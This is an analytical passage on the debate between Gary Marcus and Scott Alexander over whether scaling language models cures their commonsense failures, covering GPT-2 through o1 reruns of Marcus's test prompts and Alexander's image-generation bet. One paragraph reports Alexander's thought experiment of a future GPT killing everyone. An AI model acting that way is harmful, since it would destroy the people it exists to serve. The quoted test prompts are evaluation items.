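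Another finding in the OpenAI paper is more of a problem for Marcus. All four models still underfitted their training text, meaning they had not yet learned all the regularities they could from it, and their predictions on new text were still improving with more training. The models also did about equally well on text they had trained on and text they hadn't, and both results improved with size. Miscounting trophies would have been a serious sign of a limit if GPT-2 had already learned all it could from its data, but it had not.

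In his second reply, Alexander compared GPT-2 with the brain. GPT-2 has roughly 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion. He thought the responsible answer for the brain was that nobody knows how to calculate it, and the irresponsible answer was 100 trillion. By the second answer, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and could reason noticeably better. He couldn't see how anyone could conclude from this that nothing of the kind would ever match a brain. A connection in the brain may do much more or much less than a parameter, so the ratios mean little. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that GPT-2 was small for the task.

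Some invented probabilities show why that matters. Suppose that in January 2020 someone thought it equally likely that scaling would eventually produce reasoning and that it never would. If it never would, GPT-2 would almost certainly fail Marcus's tests, say with a probability of 0.99. If scaling would work only at a far larger size, GPT-2 would still probably fail, say with a probability of 0.95. After seeing it fail, this person should raise the probability that scaling never works from 0.50 to

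0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

That is hardly any change. But if GPT-2 was large enough that a workable method should have had an even chance of passing, the 0.95 becomes 0.50 and the result is about 0.66. Much of the disagreement is about how surprising GPT-2's failure should have been to someone who believed in scaling.

Marcus thought GPT-2's failures should have been very surprising. He wrote in The Gradient that companies had put billions of dollars into systems like GPT-2, that few systems if any had ever trained on more data, and that many of the brightest minds had worked on sentence prediction for decades. He also put GPT-2's training data at 8 million times that of Elman's networks in the 1990s, which would make theirs about five kilobytes, or a couple of pages of text. He thought the problems were "more or less the same" despite that increase.

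The increase had clearly made the output much more fluent, as Marcus himself said. It is harder to check whether reasoning had improved too. Elman's networks handled sentences of two or three words, so nobody could have given them a story about dry cleaning and compared the results. The billions of dollars were also spread over a whole field, so they are little evidence of whether this one model was large enough. OpenAI announced a model more than a hundred times larger later that year.

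### Why more data might not help

*The Next Decade in AI* contains a better argument against relying on scale, and it doesn't depend on GPT-2. Marcus describes training a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, to copy binary numbers. The training examples are all even numbers, so they always end in 0. A person who sees 0010 copied as 0010 and 1010 copied as 1010 soon gets the idea and copies 1111 correctly, but the network returns 1110.

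The reason lies in how training adjusts the connections from each input:

change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal) × (input)

When the last digit is 0 in every example, this change is always 0, so the connections from that digit keep the random values they started with. The network also learns to always output 0 in the last place, since that was right every time. Marcus had found in 1998 that adding layers, or units in each layer, didn't help. The formula explains why, since a network of this type learns nothing about what the last digit does, even if it is larger or trained on more even numbers.

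The copying example does give a reason to expect that size won't solve a problem, but it doesn't carry over easily to GPT-2. A Transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about a word in one place can help in another. The word "three" had certainly occurred in GPT-2's training data. GPT-2 had trouble with familiar words in new combinations, and the copying example doesn't show that more text and more parameters wouldn't help with those. Marcus said that only some designs have trouble with the copying task, and that much depends on how the designer sets up the problem. He still thought similar failures were widespread, and cited a program that could correctly add as many as six ones but went wrong at seven.

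### Locke's hypothesis and thought vectors

Marcus's broadest claim was that GPT-2 had served as a test of a theory of the mind. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke usually represents empiricism, while Marcus traces nativism through Plato and Kant to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky held that children are born with a universal grammar that includes the tree-like structure of sentences. GPT-2 started with no grammar, no categories such as noun and verb, and no knowledge of space, time or objects. Marcus allowed that nothing is literally a blank slate, since even GPT-2 had an architecture and learning settings, but he thought GPT-2 came "awfully close".

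His argument has four steps:

1. Empiricism implies that a learner with little built-in structure can become intelligent if it has enough experience.
2. GPT-2 had little built-in structure and a huge amount of data.
3. The knowledge it acquired was superficial and unreliable.
4. GPT-2 is therefore evidence against empiricism.

The second step is the weak point, because a huge amount of data may not be enough experience, or the right kind. Marcus himself summarized empiricism as the view that intelligence comes from sensory experience and interaction with the world. GPT-2 had neither, so an empiricist could accept all of his examples and attribute the failures to that lack. Marcus accepted that sensory input might help a little, but doubted that it would supply the internal models he thought GPT-2 lacked. He may have been right, but GPT-2 couldn't be used to test that. It also hadn't finished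 learning from its training text.

A success would also have been hard to interpret. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than large models train on. A program that needs that much more may show that language can be learned without built-in grammar, but not that children learn it that way. In *Will future deep learning models*, an essay on his website, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly separates the scientific question of whether a model is a good theory of the human mind from the engineering question of whether enlarging it is the way to build better AI. An airplane, for example, can fly without explaining how birds do. Marcus used GPT-2's failures to answer both questions, but the failures bear more directly on the engineering one.

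His article is also less one-sided than its most quotable lines suggest. He wrote that empiricism had received "every advantage in the world" and had failed, but added "so far". In the last sentence he called GPT-2 "a triumph for empiricism" and a sign that it was time to invest in other approaches. The triumph was presumably GPT-2's fluency, which it had learned without any of the machinery that Chomsky thought necessary.

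Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of Geoffrey Hinton's "thought vectors" too. These were the lists of numbers that Hinton had suggested, in 2015, would eventually give programs something like common sense. His example used words. Take the vector for Paris, subtract the one for France, add the one for Italy, and the result is Rome. A toy version needs only two numbers for each word, the first standing for the country and the second for how much the word resembles a capital city:

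Paris (2, 9) − France (2, 1) + Italy (7, 1) = Rome (7, 9)

Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings. The largest GPT-2 uses 1,600 numbers for each token and updates them in each of its 48 layers. It has no explicit trees or other symbols for the structure of a sentence. Marcus concluded that such vectors can predict the category of the next word but "don't really embody thoughts" reliably enough to be useful.

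GPT-2's performance fits that description, but it doesn't show that the vectors caused its failures. A list of numbers can encode a location or a tree if the network learns how during training, and GPT-2 may not have learned to do so reliably. This possibility is consistent with Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, in which he argued that some neural networks do manipulate symbols, sometimes without their designers intending it.

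### What Marcus proposed instead

The Gradient article ends by recommending "different approaches" without saying which. A month later, Marcus proposed a hybrid of deep learning and symbol manipulation, together with a large store of explicit knowledge, a way to reason with it, and cognitive models that the system updates as events unfold.

Marcus used "symbol manipulation" to mean what ordinary computer programs do with variables, each of which can stand for any member of a class. The rule y = x + 2 works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried. A program with the rule "output x" would have copied 1111 correctly on the first attempt. Marcus thought people use something similar, and cited his own 1999 experiment with seven-month-old infants. After hearing syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta", the infants recognized the same pattern in different syllables.

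One part of a hybrid might turn the first sentence of the dry cleaner's story into a record of the clothes and their location. The system would also have a rule that objects stay where they are unless something moves them. The speaker hasn't picked the clothes up yet, so the recorded location doesn't change, and the system gives it as the answer. The answer would be the same on every run. For the broken bottle, the store of knowledge would contain a general rule that when a container of liquid breaks, some of the liquid probably escapes, whatever the liquid or the size of the bottle.

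Marcus had a precedent in SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd built around 1970, which kept an internal model of a set of toy blocks and reasoned about where they were. But SHRDLU only had to deal with blocks. The hard part of the dry-cleaning story is turning ordinary sentences into the right record, which is also where the programs in the family-relationship study had struggled. Marcus admitted that symbolic machinery "tells nothing about *learning*", which is why he wanted to combine it with deep learning.

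Marcus thought that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". As evidence that hybrids work, he cited Google Search, an OpenAI system that solved a Rubik's cube, and AlphaGo, a Go program that combines neural networks with a search through possible moves. But he had rejected the computer scientist Rich Sutton's case for general learning methods partly because their successes came from closed domains such as games. AlphaGo and the Rubik's cube system also deal with small worlds that have fixed rules, so the same objection applies to them. Marcus also had no hybrid that could answer the prompts he gave GPT-2. GPT-2's failures were evidence that it needed something more, but they couldn't show that symbols were the missing part.

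### What GPT-2 got right

The blogger nostalgebraist thought that critics like Marcus were ignoring the more interesting half of the evidence. The essay "Human psycholinguists: a critical appraisal" came out at the end of 2019, a few weeks before the Gradient article. It responds to a passage from September 2019 in which Marcus wrote that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, the building of a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts. Alexander recommended the essay in his second reply in 2022.

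Much of nostalgebraist's case comes from *The Algebraic Mind*, which the blogger had read and admired as a teenager. In it, Marcus examined 21 neural networks that were supposed to model the English past tense. He found that the ones closest to implementing a rule, such as adding "-ed" to any verb, did best. He concluded that researchers should ask which design features the successful networks had in common, not just whether some network could do the job. He also insisted that he opposed only networks with very little built-in structure.

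In 2001 no program could write a decent paragraph, but by 2019, nostalgebraist argued, there was a spectacularly successful network to examine. GPT-2 wrote long sentences with correct verb agreement, correct irregular forms and clauses that fitted together, and with some extra training it could imitate Vladimir Nabokov's style. Students of the mind would learn something important whether or not this kind of writing requires compositionality. If it does, GPT-2 has compositionality in some form that isn't obvious from its design. If it doesn't, a great deal of language works without something linguists had thought essential.

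In the essay, nostalgebraist accepts that GPT-2 knew very little about the world and reports mixed results on the wug test, which checks whether a child can add the right ending to an invented word. Nostalgebraist considered it a discovery that a machine could write well while failing tests that small children pass, because nobody had known that one ability could exist with so little of the other.

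The argument is good on grammar and style, where GPT-2 clearly succeeded. It is weaker on compositionality, because compositionality concerns meaning and GPT-2 trained only on words. A reader raised this objection, and nostalgebraist replied that it would apply equally to every other property of meaning, so there was no reason to single out compositionality. That is fair, but it leaves open whether GPT-2 connected the parts of a sentence with anything beyond other words. Linguists have since taken up the wider question of whether language models really learn language. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, describe colleagues who still maintain that the models don't, and that it would tell us nothing about human learning if they did.

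About a year after the essay, nostalgebraist returned to it during an annual exercise in which users of LessWrong reassess old posts. *The LessWrong 2019 Review* set aside mid-December to mid-January for these reviews, which dates the reassessment to the winter of 2020–21. The author still thought that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language and that prominent linguists were wrong to ignore it, but took back three other things:

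- The essay had suggested that the Transformer's design was specially suited to language. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 made this look much less likely. The first suggested that an older type of network might do as well with far more data and computation, and the second found that Transformers behave similarly with images, video and mathematics.
- The essay had assumed that Marcus shared its author's outlook and was misreading the evidence. The author now believed that Marcus would reject programs like GPT-2 whatever they managed to do.
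- The essay had exaggerated how closely recent networks resembled what Marcus wanted in 2001. He had wanted designers to build in human knowledge of how language works. The Transformer has more structure than the simplest networks, but nobody designed that structure to encode rules of grammar.

The first and third corrections change what GPT-2's fluency is evidence for. The original essay could treat that fluency as a success for built-in structure, which would partly vindicate the younger Marcus. If the Transformer is a general-purpose design with no grammar built in, then Marcus was right in January 2020 to call GPT-2 close to a blank slate. But then a nearly blank slate had learned English grammar from 40 gigabytes of web pages, and empiricists could cite that as evidence for their view.

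## What happened when later models were given the same prompts?

People soon had a direct way to test Marcus's claim that more data and computing power would not fix GPT-2's faults. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had a similar design and the same training task as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, 116 times as many. Anyone with access could type in Marcus's prompts and see whether scaling had helped. People later repeated the test with newer models, and the answers improved a great deal. The reason for the improvement is harder to establish, because most of the tests were tiny and the later models had also received post-training.

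### The first reruns

Gwern Branwen, who had tried to get Pope's couplets out of GPT-2, was one of the first to try Marcus's prompts on a later model. Gwern (2020) used GPT-3 in June 2020, with no training beyond next-word prediction. A LessWrong user tried them separately and reported that both had found that GPT-3 handled Marcus's examples well.

The LessWrong user set up a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. The prompt described Hawking as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly. In the generated replies, two plates with one cookie each made two cookies, an anvil crushed a foot, drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle was fatal, and A was bigger than C if A was bigger than B and B was bigger than C. GPT-2 had failed versions of all four questions. With three plates, though, Hawking's answer was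 eight cookies. GPT-3 then generated the questioner's next line, which corrected Hawking and gave the right total.

The user took this as a sign that GPT-3 knew more than its first answer had shown. That seems fair, since the correction included the right number. But this test was looser than Marcus's. It turned his unfinished sentences into questions, used fewer plates, and strongly hinted that the answers should be right, so it shows what GPT-3 could do with help.

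Branwen thought that help was fair. A good answer shows that a model has some knowledge, but a bad one may only mean that the prompt was badly written or the sampling settings were poor. He compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly pass by accident. He therefore thought the test should be "whether any prompt works".

A model can fairly easily pass by accident when the answers are short. Another LessWrong user asked AI Dungeon about four plates with two cookies on each, and needed 20 attempts to get "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8". A program picking whole numbers from 1 to 20 at random would hit eight at least once in 20 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Branwen's rule is safer when the right answer is long and specific, or when the same prompt keeps producing it. Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 still struggled with the kind of common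 sense that people find effortless after childhood.

### A new list of failures

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that too little had changed. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. The article printed six failures. In one, someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 continued a story about a defense lawyer with a stained suit by having the lawyer wear an expensive bathing suit to court. They also reused the question about where clothes left at the dry cleaner's were. GPT-2 had answered that they were at the speaker's mother's house, while GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes," without giving a location.

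Marcus and Davis wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit", but the hundredfold increase was in parameters. By their own figure of 450 gigabytes, GPT-3 was trained on about 11 times as much text as GPT-2.

Marcus and Davis (2020) listed all 157 tests on a separate page, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Most of the tests were prompts that Summers-Stay had run at two settings, greedy decoding and sampling. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers in between, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and thrown out the ones it answered sensibly without keeping a record.

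The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Marcus and Davis had screened the prompts for failure. They had, and they said so on the page with the full list of prompts, though not in the magazine. Because of the screening, the results can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 failed at questions of this kind, but the failures were still real.

The failures were less stable than they looked. AI Dungeon had failed every prompt that survived the screening, yet GPT-3 then passed 45 per cent of the tests. Some of the difference may be because the game was set up to tell stories, but the list also contains prompts that GPT-3 failed at one setting and passed at the other. In the magazine, GPT-3 gets a dining table through a narrow doorway by sawing the door in half, while at the other setting it took the table apart. Stirring lemonade with a cigarette leads to the founding of the Cremation Association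 of North America in the magazine's version. At the other setting, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

The grape juice prompt was one of four. When GPT-3 always took the most probable token, the drinker ended up in the hospital in the other three: one with cranberry juice and a little bleach, one with suntan lotion, and one with lubricant. Marcus and Davis marked those three as successes and the grape juice as a failure, but GPT-3 had given all four nearly the same ending. It had probably learned that stories end badly when a character pours something into a drink by mistake. If so, the three successes are no better evidence of understanding than the failure, and the score overstates how much GPT-3 understood.

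Marcus and Davis expected GPT-3's defenders to reword the prompts. They had found one rewording that worked, a longer prompt that asked whether the grape juice mixture was dangerous or safe. GPT-3 correctly answered that it was safe, though a random guess between the two options would be right half the time. They objected that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work.

### Alexander's fifteen prompts

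In June 2022, Alexander ran his own test for *My Bet*. He gave nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and the six from MIT Technology Review, to what he called the latest OpenAI model, an advanced version of GPT-3. He kept Marcus's exact wording. For each GPT-2 prompt, he also tried a similar example in case OpenAI had added Marcus's to the training data by hand. He concluded that it hadn't, but he doesn't print the similar examples or the model's answers to them.

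He counted between five and seven of the nine answers as right. In the five clearly correct ones, two trophies and another made three, four plates with a cookie on each held 4 cookies, drinking hydrochloric acid would probably kill you, the speaker from Mykonos spoke Greek, and the one from Hamburg spoke German. He marked two answers as doubtful, one in which a speaker from Trenton spoke Spanish and one in which an anvil made a foot "tend to bleed". In the two clear failures, the lost keys had moved to a purse, and a broken bottle still held a third of a litre after all the water had come out.

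Alexander blamed unclear wording for most of the errors. He didn't discuss the bottle error, which is harder to excuse, although Marcus's prompt ends with "leaving roughly," which somewhat suggests that an amount should follow. He was also generous about the Hamburg answer, whose speaker grew up in the city and speaks fluent German but adds, "I am not a native speaker."

He gave the new model a score of 4.5 on the six GPT-3 prompts. Within days, Davis and Marcus reran their whole list, including those six, in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

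| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020, as printed | Alexander's mark, 2022 | Davis and Marcus's mark, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | the drinker dies | right | flawed |
| Table wider than the doorway | saw the door in half | right | success |
| Lawyer with a bathing suit | wears it to court | half right | failure |
| A present for Jack, who has a top | "He will get a top" | wrong | failure |
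| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | right | success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | a cremation business | right | success |

The marks differ on two prompts. For the grape juice, Davis and Marcus got a weaker answer, that the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine. For the lawyer, they got an answer very like Alexander's but failed it because it also suggested that a court might allow a bathing suit in hot weather. No answer to the prompt about Jack passed. Marcus and Davis had borrowed that prompt from a 1972 doctoral thesis, and the intended ending was that Jack would make the buyer take the second top back, but in Alexander's run the model wrote that Jack "will like a bottom".

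Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Chance could also look like improvement. A model unchanged since 2020, still passing each prompt 45 per cent of the time, would get at least four of the six right in about 26 per cent of reruns. The 2020 model had already passed two of the six, the table and the lemonade, at its other setting. The nine GPT-2 prompts are much stronger evidence of improvement. A program with the 20.6 per cent accuracy that Marcus had reported for GPT-2 would get five or more of nine right only about 2 per cent of the time.

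### Larger, or better trained?

In "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", Alexander describes the model he tested as a "shiny new bigger version of GPT-3" but never names it. It was almost certainly text-davinci-002, the model Davis and Marcus used. The first 15 words of the answer they got about the lawyer matched his, except that theirs had "attire for court" where his had "court attire".

That model belonged to the InstructGPT series, which OpenAI made by post-training GPT-3. OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022) lists the largest version at 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. This doesn't prove that text-davinci-002 was the same size, but it doesn't support the claim that it was "bigger" either.

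In post-training, OpenAI trained the model further on answers that people had written and on some of the model's own answers that human raters had given top marks. Many users believed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a more elaborate method in which a model practises producing answers that people are likely to prefer. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects this mistake. Marcus seems to have made it too, since he credited "some reinforcement learning" with a small part of the improvement. OpenAI later classed text-davinci-002 as part of a newer series, GPT-3.5, so the model's original training on text may also have been different.

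Post-training could improve the scores without making the model any better at reasoning. A model trained on questions followed by good answers is more likely to treat Marcus's prompts as puzzles. GPT-3 might already have been able to add up the trophies, or the extra training may have taught it something new. Alexander's test can't separate these possibilities from each other or from an effect of size, so it isn't clear evidence that a larger model fixes a smaller one's mistakes.

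The reruns from 2020 come closer to that. Branwen's GPT-3 had no post-training, and by the LessWrong user's account it did well on examples that GPT-2 had failed. Greater size probably did fix the failures on many of Marcus's original examples, two years before Alexander tried them. The evidence is informal, and it comes from people who thought it fair to adjust a prompt until it worked. But Marcus agreed in his reply to Alexander that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2", though he was less sure that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3.

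### Fewer mistakes, or a model of the world?

Marcus's doubt came from the rerun with Davis. They put 80 prompts to text-davinci-002 and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50 per cent, against 45 per cent in 2020, which they called a slight improvement. With so few tests, chance could shift the difference by about 13 points either way, so the true change might have been anything from a small decline to a gain of 18 points. In 2020 they had also "firmly" discouraged researchers from using this list to measure progress.

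Davis and Marcus also marked strictly. In one prompt, a restaurant serves cold tomato soup without a spoon. In the new model's answer, the diner sensibly asked the waiter for one, but the answer included using a fork if there were no spoons, and they marked it as a failure. They noted that the model gave far fewer bizarre answers than in 2020, kept to the subject, and varied less from run to run. A count of passes and failures doesn't show most of these changes. In the drink prompts, for example, not every mixture was poisonous any more. Bleach now made the drinker spit out the juice, and grape juice was probably fine, although suntan lotion was said to have no effect.

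Some answers got worse. GPT-2 had answered that there were seventeen frogs on the log, and GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but text-davinci-002 answered five. The same model correctly named the three people left at a party after four others had gone, and the two things left on a desk after someone put away the scissors and a pencil. LeCun, who treated numbers as a special difficulty in 2019, would have expected this, but a single frog question can't show whether he was right.

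Four prompts about an astronaut on the Moon, none of which involve counting, are better evidence for Marcus. Two put her in the Sea of Tranquility, which faces the Earth, and two on the far side, from which the Earth is never visible. In each place, she looks toward the Earth during a solar eclipse on Earth in one prompt and a lunar eclipse in the other. The model failed all four. On the far side, it had her watching the Moon's shadow move across the Earth. The mistake is clear to anyone who pictures the Sun, Moon and Earth in a line, and no ambiguity in the wording explains it.

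Marcus used results like these to distinguish getting an example right from fixing the fault it was meant to expose. He agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw "zero qualitative change" and no reason to think the models had acquired the world model he thought GPT-2 lacked. He thought they had more data about how people use words, which makes a pattern-matcher right more often but still easy to break.

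His newest example used a trick that was popular that spring. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt had raised GPT-3's scores on some problem-solving tests. Davis added it to a question asking when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, will be alive again. The model's answer was that burying the cow takes a few hours and a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest. Davis posted more failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). He described them as "somewhat cherry-picked", though typical of most of what he had tried, and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one of the stories.

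In his second reply, Alexander questioned whether a world model is something a program either has or lacks. He thought that people have world models only in the sense that they have utility functions, the consistent scales of preference that economists use to describe choices. In both cases, a mess of mental habits comes close to the ideal when it is working well. Programs might therefore approach a world model gradually as they grew, as the GPT models had slowly learned to multiply two-digit and then three-digit numbers. He imagined a test containing every reasoning problem one might ask a person. If GPT-2 got 20 per cent and GPT-3 got 40, he asked, why shouldn't some later version get 100? Marcus had not named any kind of problem that such programs would never solve. Alexander put the odds that his own picture was right at close to 50-50.

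Both accounts fit the 2022 results. Whether the model had no world model but more text to draw on, or had a weak but growing world model, it should have got more of the familiar questions right and still got the Moon question wrong. Telling the two accounts apart would have required testing many variants of each question on several models. Under Alexander's account, failures should become less common at a similar rate across all variants as the models improve. Under Marcus's, failures should persist on sufficiently unusual variants, however well the models do on the standard version.

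Neither man changed his mind. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered the title question "Probably so." Steven Pinker, commenting the same month, also doubted that each larger model would avoid the previous one's blunders. He thought that huge training sets could at best make up for the lack of a world model.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, had answered all fifteen prompts correctly. The tester had first told it to complete each prompt in 50 words or less, mainly to save time, which made the task a little clearer than it had been for earlier models.

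One commenter objected that the prompts were by then famous and almost certainly in the training data, and that OpenAI might have added correct answers on purpose. The reply was that rephrased versions of a couple of the prompts had worked just as well. Another commenter pointed out that most web pages containing Marcus's prompts printed GPT-3's wrong answers next to them. A program that only copied what usually follows a phrase would repeat those mistakes. If GPT-4 had instead learned to avoid the wrong answers by reading mockery of them, it was doing more than the cutting and pasting that Marcus and Davis had described.

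By then Marcus had moved on to a question about position, and wrote that GPT-4 could not understand the word "third". In a short test in the same discussion, GPT-4 correctly found the third item in a list and the third word of a sentence. When asked for the third letter of the third word in another sentence, it took the third word to be "third" when it was "the". The person running the test didn't notice the mistake until someone else pointed it out, the kind of oversight Sarah Constantin had described. Other commenters blamed the fact that GPT-4 receives text as tokens, not letters. That probably explains some of its spelling trouble, but choosing the wrong word is a different kind of mistake.

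In February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* again tried a newer model on the kind of tasks Marcus had given an older one. Marcus had used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. He had asked it for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, and it left out several states. He had also asked it to count the vowels in the names of the Canadian provinces. The tester gave the request about the states to o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It listed all 50 states, added a column for population density, and counted the vowels in the states' names. The tester expected some of the figures to be wrong, but the errors Marcus had found did not appear.

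The tester attributed the improvement to training rather than size, describing o1 as a language model with "a bunch of extra reinforcement learning" that can check its own work. GPT-2 had to produce the number of frogs as its next word. A model like o1 can first write down that six minus two is four and that four plus three is seven, and it can go back if something looks wrong. Alexander was right to expect the mistakes to disappear, but his explanation, a model that is "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", doesn't fit this case. The change doesn't fit Marcus's proposals especially well either, since it came from more training rather than built-in rules or a store of explicit knowledge.

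Marcus and Davis kept looking for failures. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists October 2024 tests of o1-preview on math and science problems, and a December 2024 article with Marcus about generative AI's "persistent trouble with compositionality and parts".

Far stronger models have since replaced o1. AI systems settled a famous problem in fluid dynamics in 2026, and systems that can do that are unlikely to have much trouble with Marcus's prompt about frogs. Still, skill at hard problems doesn't guarantee reliability on unusual versions of easy ones. GPT-4, for example, decoded a common cipher but garbled a rare one. The family-relationship puzzles that Marcus cited in 2020 test this kind of reliability better than his own prompts do, because a program can keep generating new ones. The strongest reasoning models did far better on those puzzles than a small one, which suggests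 that size still matters even when models have learned to work through a problem in writing, though the models differ in other ways too.

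## What would each side have counted as decisive?

Neither man changed his mind when models gave better answers to the old prompts, and it is not obvious what would have persuaded either of them. In 2019 Alexander had described intelligence in a way that no success by a machine could contradict. In January 2020 Marcus had named a result that would prove his opponents right, but he had not said how much of it he needed to see. Both later became more specific, usually because someone had proposed a bet.

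### What could have counted against Alexander?

Alexander thought intelligence was brute-force pattern matching, in people as well as programs, so no achievement, however impressive, would have convinced him that a program had gained some further ingredient. In his thought experiment, even a program that proves P ≠ NP is still a brute-force pattern matcher. Failures didn't count much against his view either, because he expected a program as weak as GPT-2 to fail at most things.

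Scott Alexander's 2019 posts don't name a failure that would have changed his mind. They do claim that AIs "can learn" the faculties they lack, which would have been hard to maintain if models had grown a thousandfold and still miscounted trophies. He came closer to naming one in 2022, when *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* described a decade in which everyone expected the gains from larger networks to run out, and they didn't. If those gains had stopped for good, that would presumably have counted against him.

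Alexander also gave reasons from biology that could turn out to be wrong. When one part of the brain dies, another can usually take over, which suggested to him that the parts are not built very differently. He thought the roughly five million years between chimpanzees and humans were enough to enlarge a brain but not to invent a fundamentally new one. He would have to give up much of this argument if people keep track of events using a specialized circuit that no other part of the brain could replace. He acknowledged this possibility, writing that maybe the prefrontal cortex "actually is magic".

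In the same post, Alexander makes a fallback argument that doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. He imagines that a future GPT has killed everyone, and that alien archaeologists later decide it never had true intelligence because it was only copying the conquerors in its training data. He asks what difference that would make. He argues that machines can go very far without being generally intelligent. In 1979, the writer Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster might find chess boring and prefer poetry, but Deep Blue did it without even being able to play checkers. This is a good reason to take such machines seriously, but it doesn't address the question he and Marcus were arguing about.

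Alexander made his most important concession in *My Bet*, where he accepted that Marcus might be right that GPT was at least one scientific revolution away from humanlike intelligence. He reasoned from the old chatbot ELIZA, which would respond to "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation by starting again from the beginning. If an ELIZA 2.0 instead asked why the user was saying hello now, without anyone having programmed that reply, a critic could still say that it had nothing like human intelligence. Alexander denied only that Marcus's examples showed GPT to be that far away.

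The corrected answers therefore didn't refute Marcus, and Alexander said so. But ELIZA 2.0 fixes one complaint, while GPT-3 had fixed many at once and gained abilities that nobody had planned, such as three-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words. The more often that happens, the less a new model resembles a patched ELIZA. Alexander didn't claim a deeper argument. He wrote that he was "a dumb pattern-matcher" himself, and that in his experience Marcus's articles on what AI can't do were usually followed by an AI that could do it.

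### The wager with Vitor

*My Bet* is named after a bet about AI-generated pictures. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, made mistakes when asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor thought they arose because image generators and language models lack an internal world model, and that solving them would be about as hard as solving AI altogether. Vitor also reminded Alexander that in 2020 he had expected models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, and they had not appeared.

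Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, from July 2025, gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give five prompts to the best image generator either of them could access. One prompt was for stained glass showing a woman in a library and, on her shoulder, a raven holding a key. Another was for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The program would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win $100 if three of the five prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

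| Date | Model | Prompts satisfied | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI (Alexander had claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Branwen agreed that he had won |

Alexander announced victory after three months but had to withdraw the claim when Surge AI's evaluators found a llama without a proper bell on its tail and a basketball that was more orange than red.

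The bet's terms favoured Alexander. A model that gets any given picture right one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in ten pictures. It has about a 77 per cent chance of doing that on at least three of five prompts, which would have won the bet. Alexander reports that GPT-4o produced all five pictures on the first try, far better than the terms required.

The result counts against Vitor's view that this would be about as hard as solving AI altogether. It is also a little awkward for Alexander, because it took three years rather than a few months, and DALL-E 3, which he had named in 2022 as the model likely to solve these problems, satisfied only two prompts.

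Scott Alexander restated his thesis that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding, because people call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as the ones humans can match. He added that humans still had much more of "a certain form of mental agency", but thought this too was a difference of degree.

He then gave GPT-4o a harder prompt: a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. It didn't get the picture quite right. A smart person can follow a prompt of any length, so he asked whether the model differed from people in kind after all. He answered that the model is like someone trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and that it would improve when it could draw a part, check the prompt, and continue. He admitted that he couldn't prove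 this, and that the comparison is odd because the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time.

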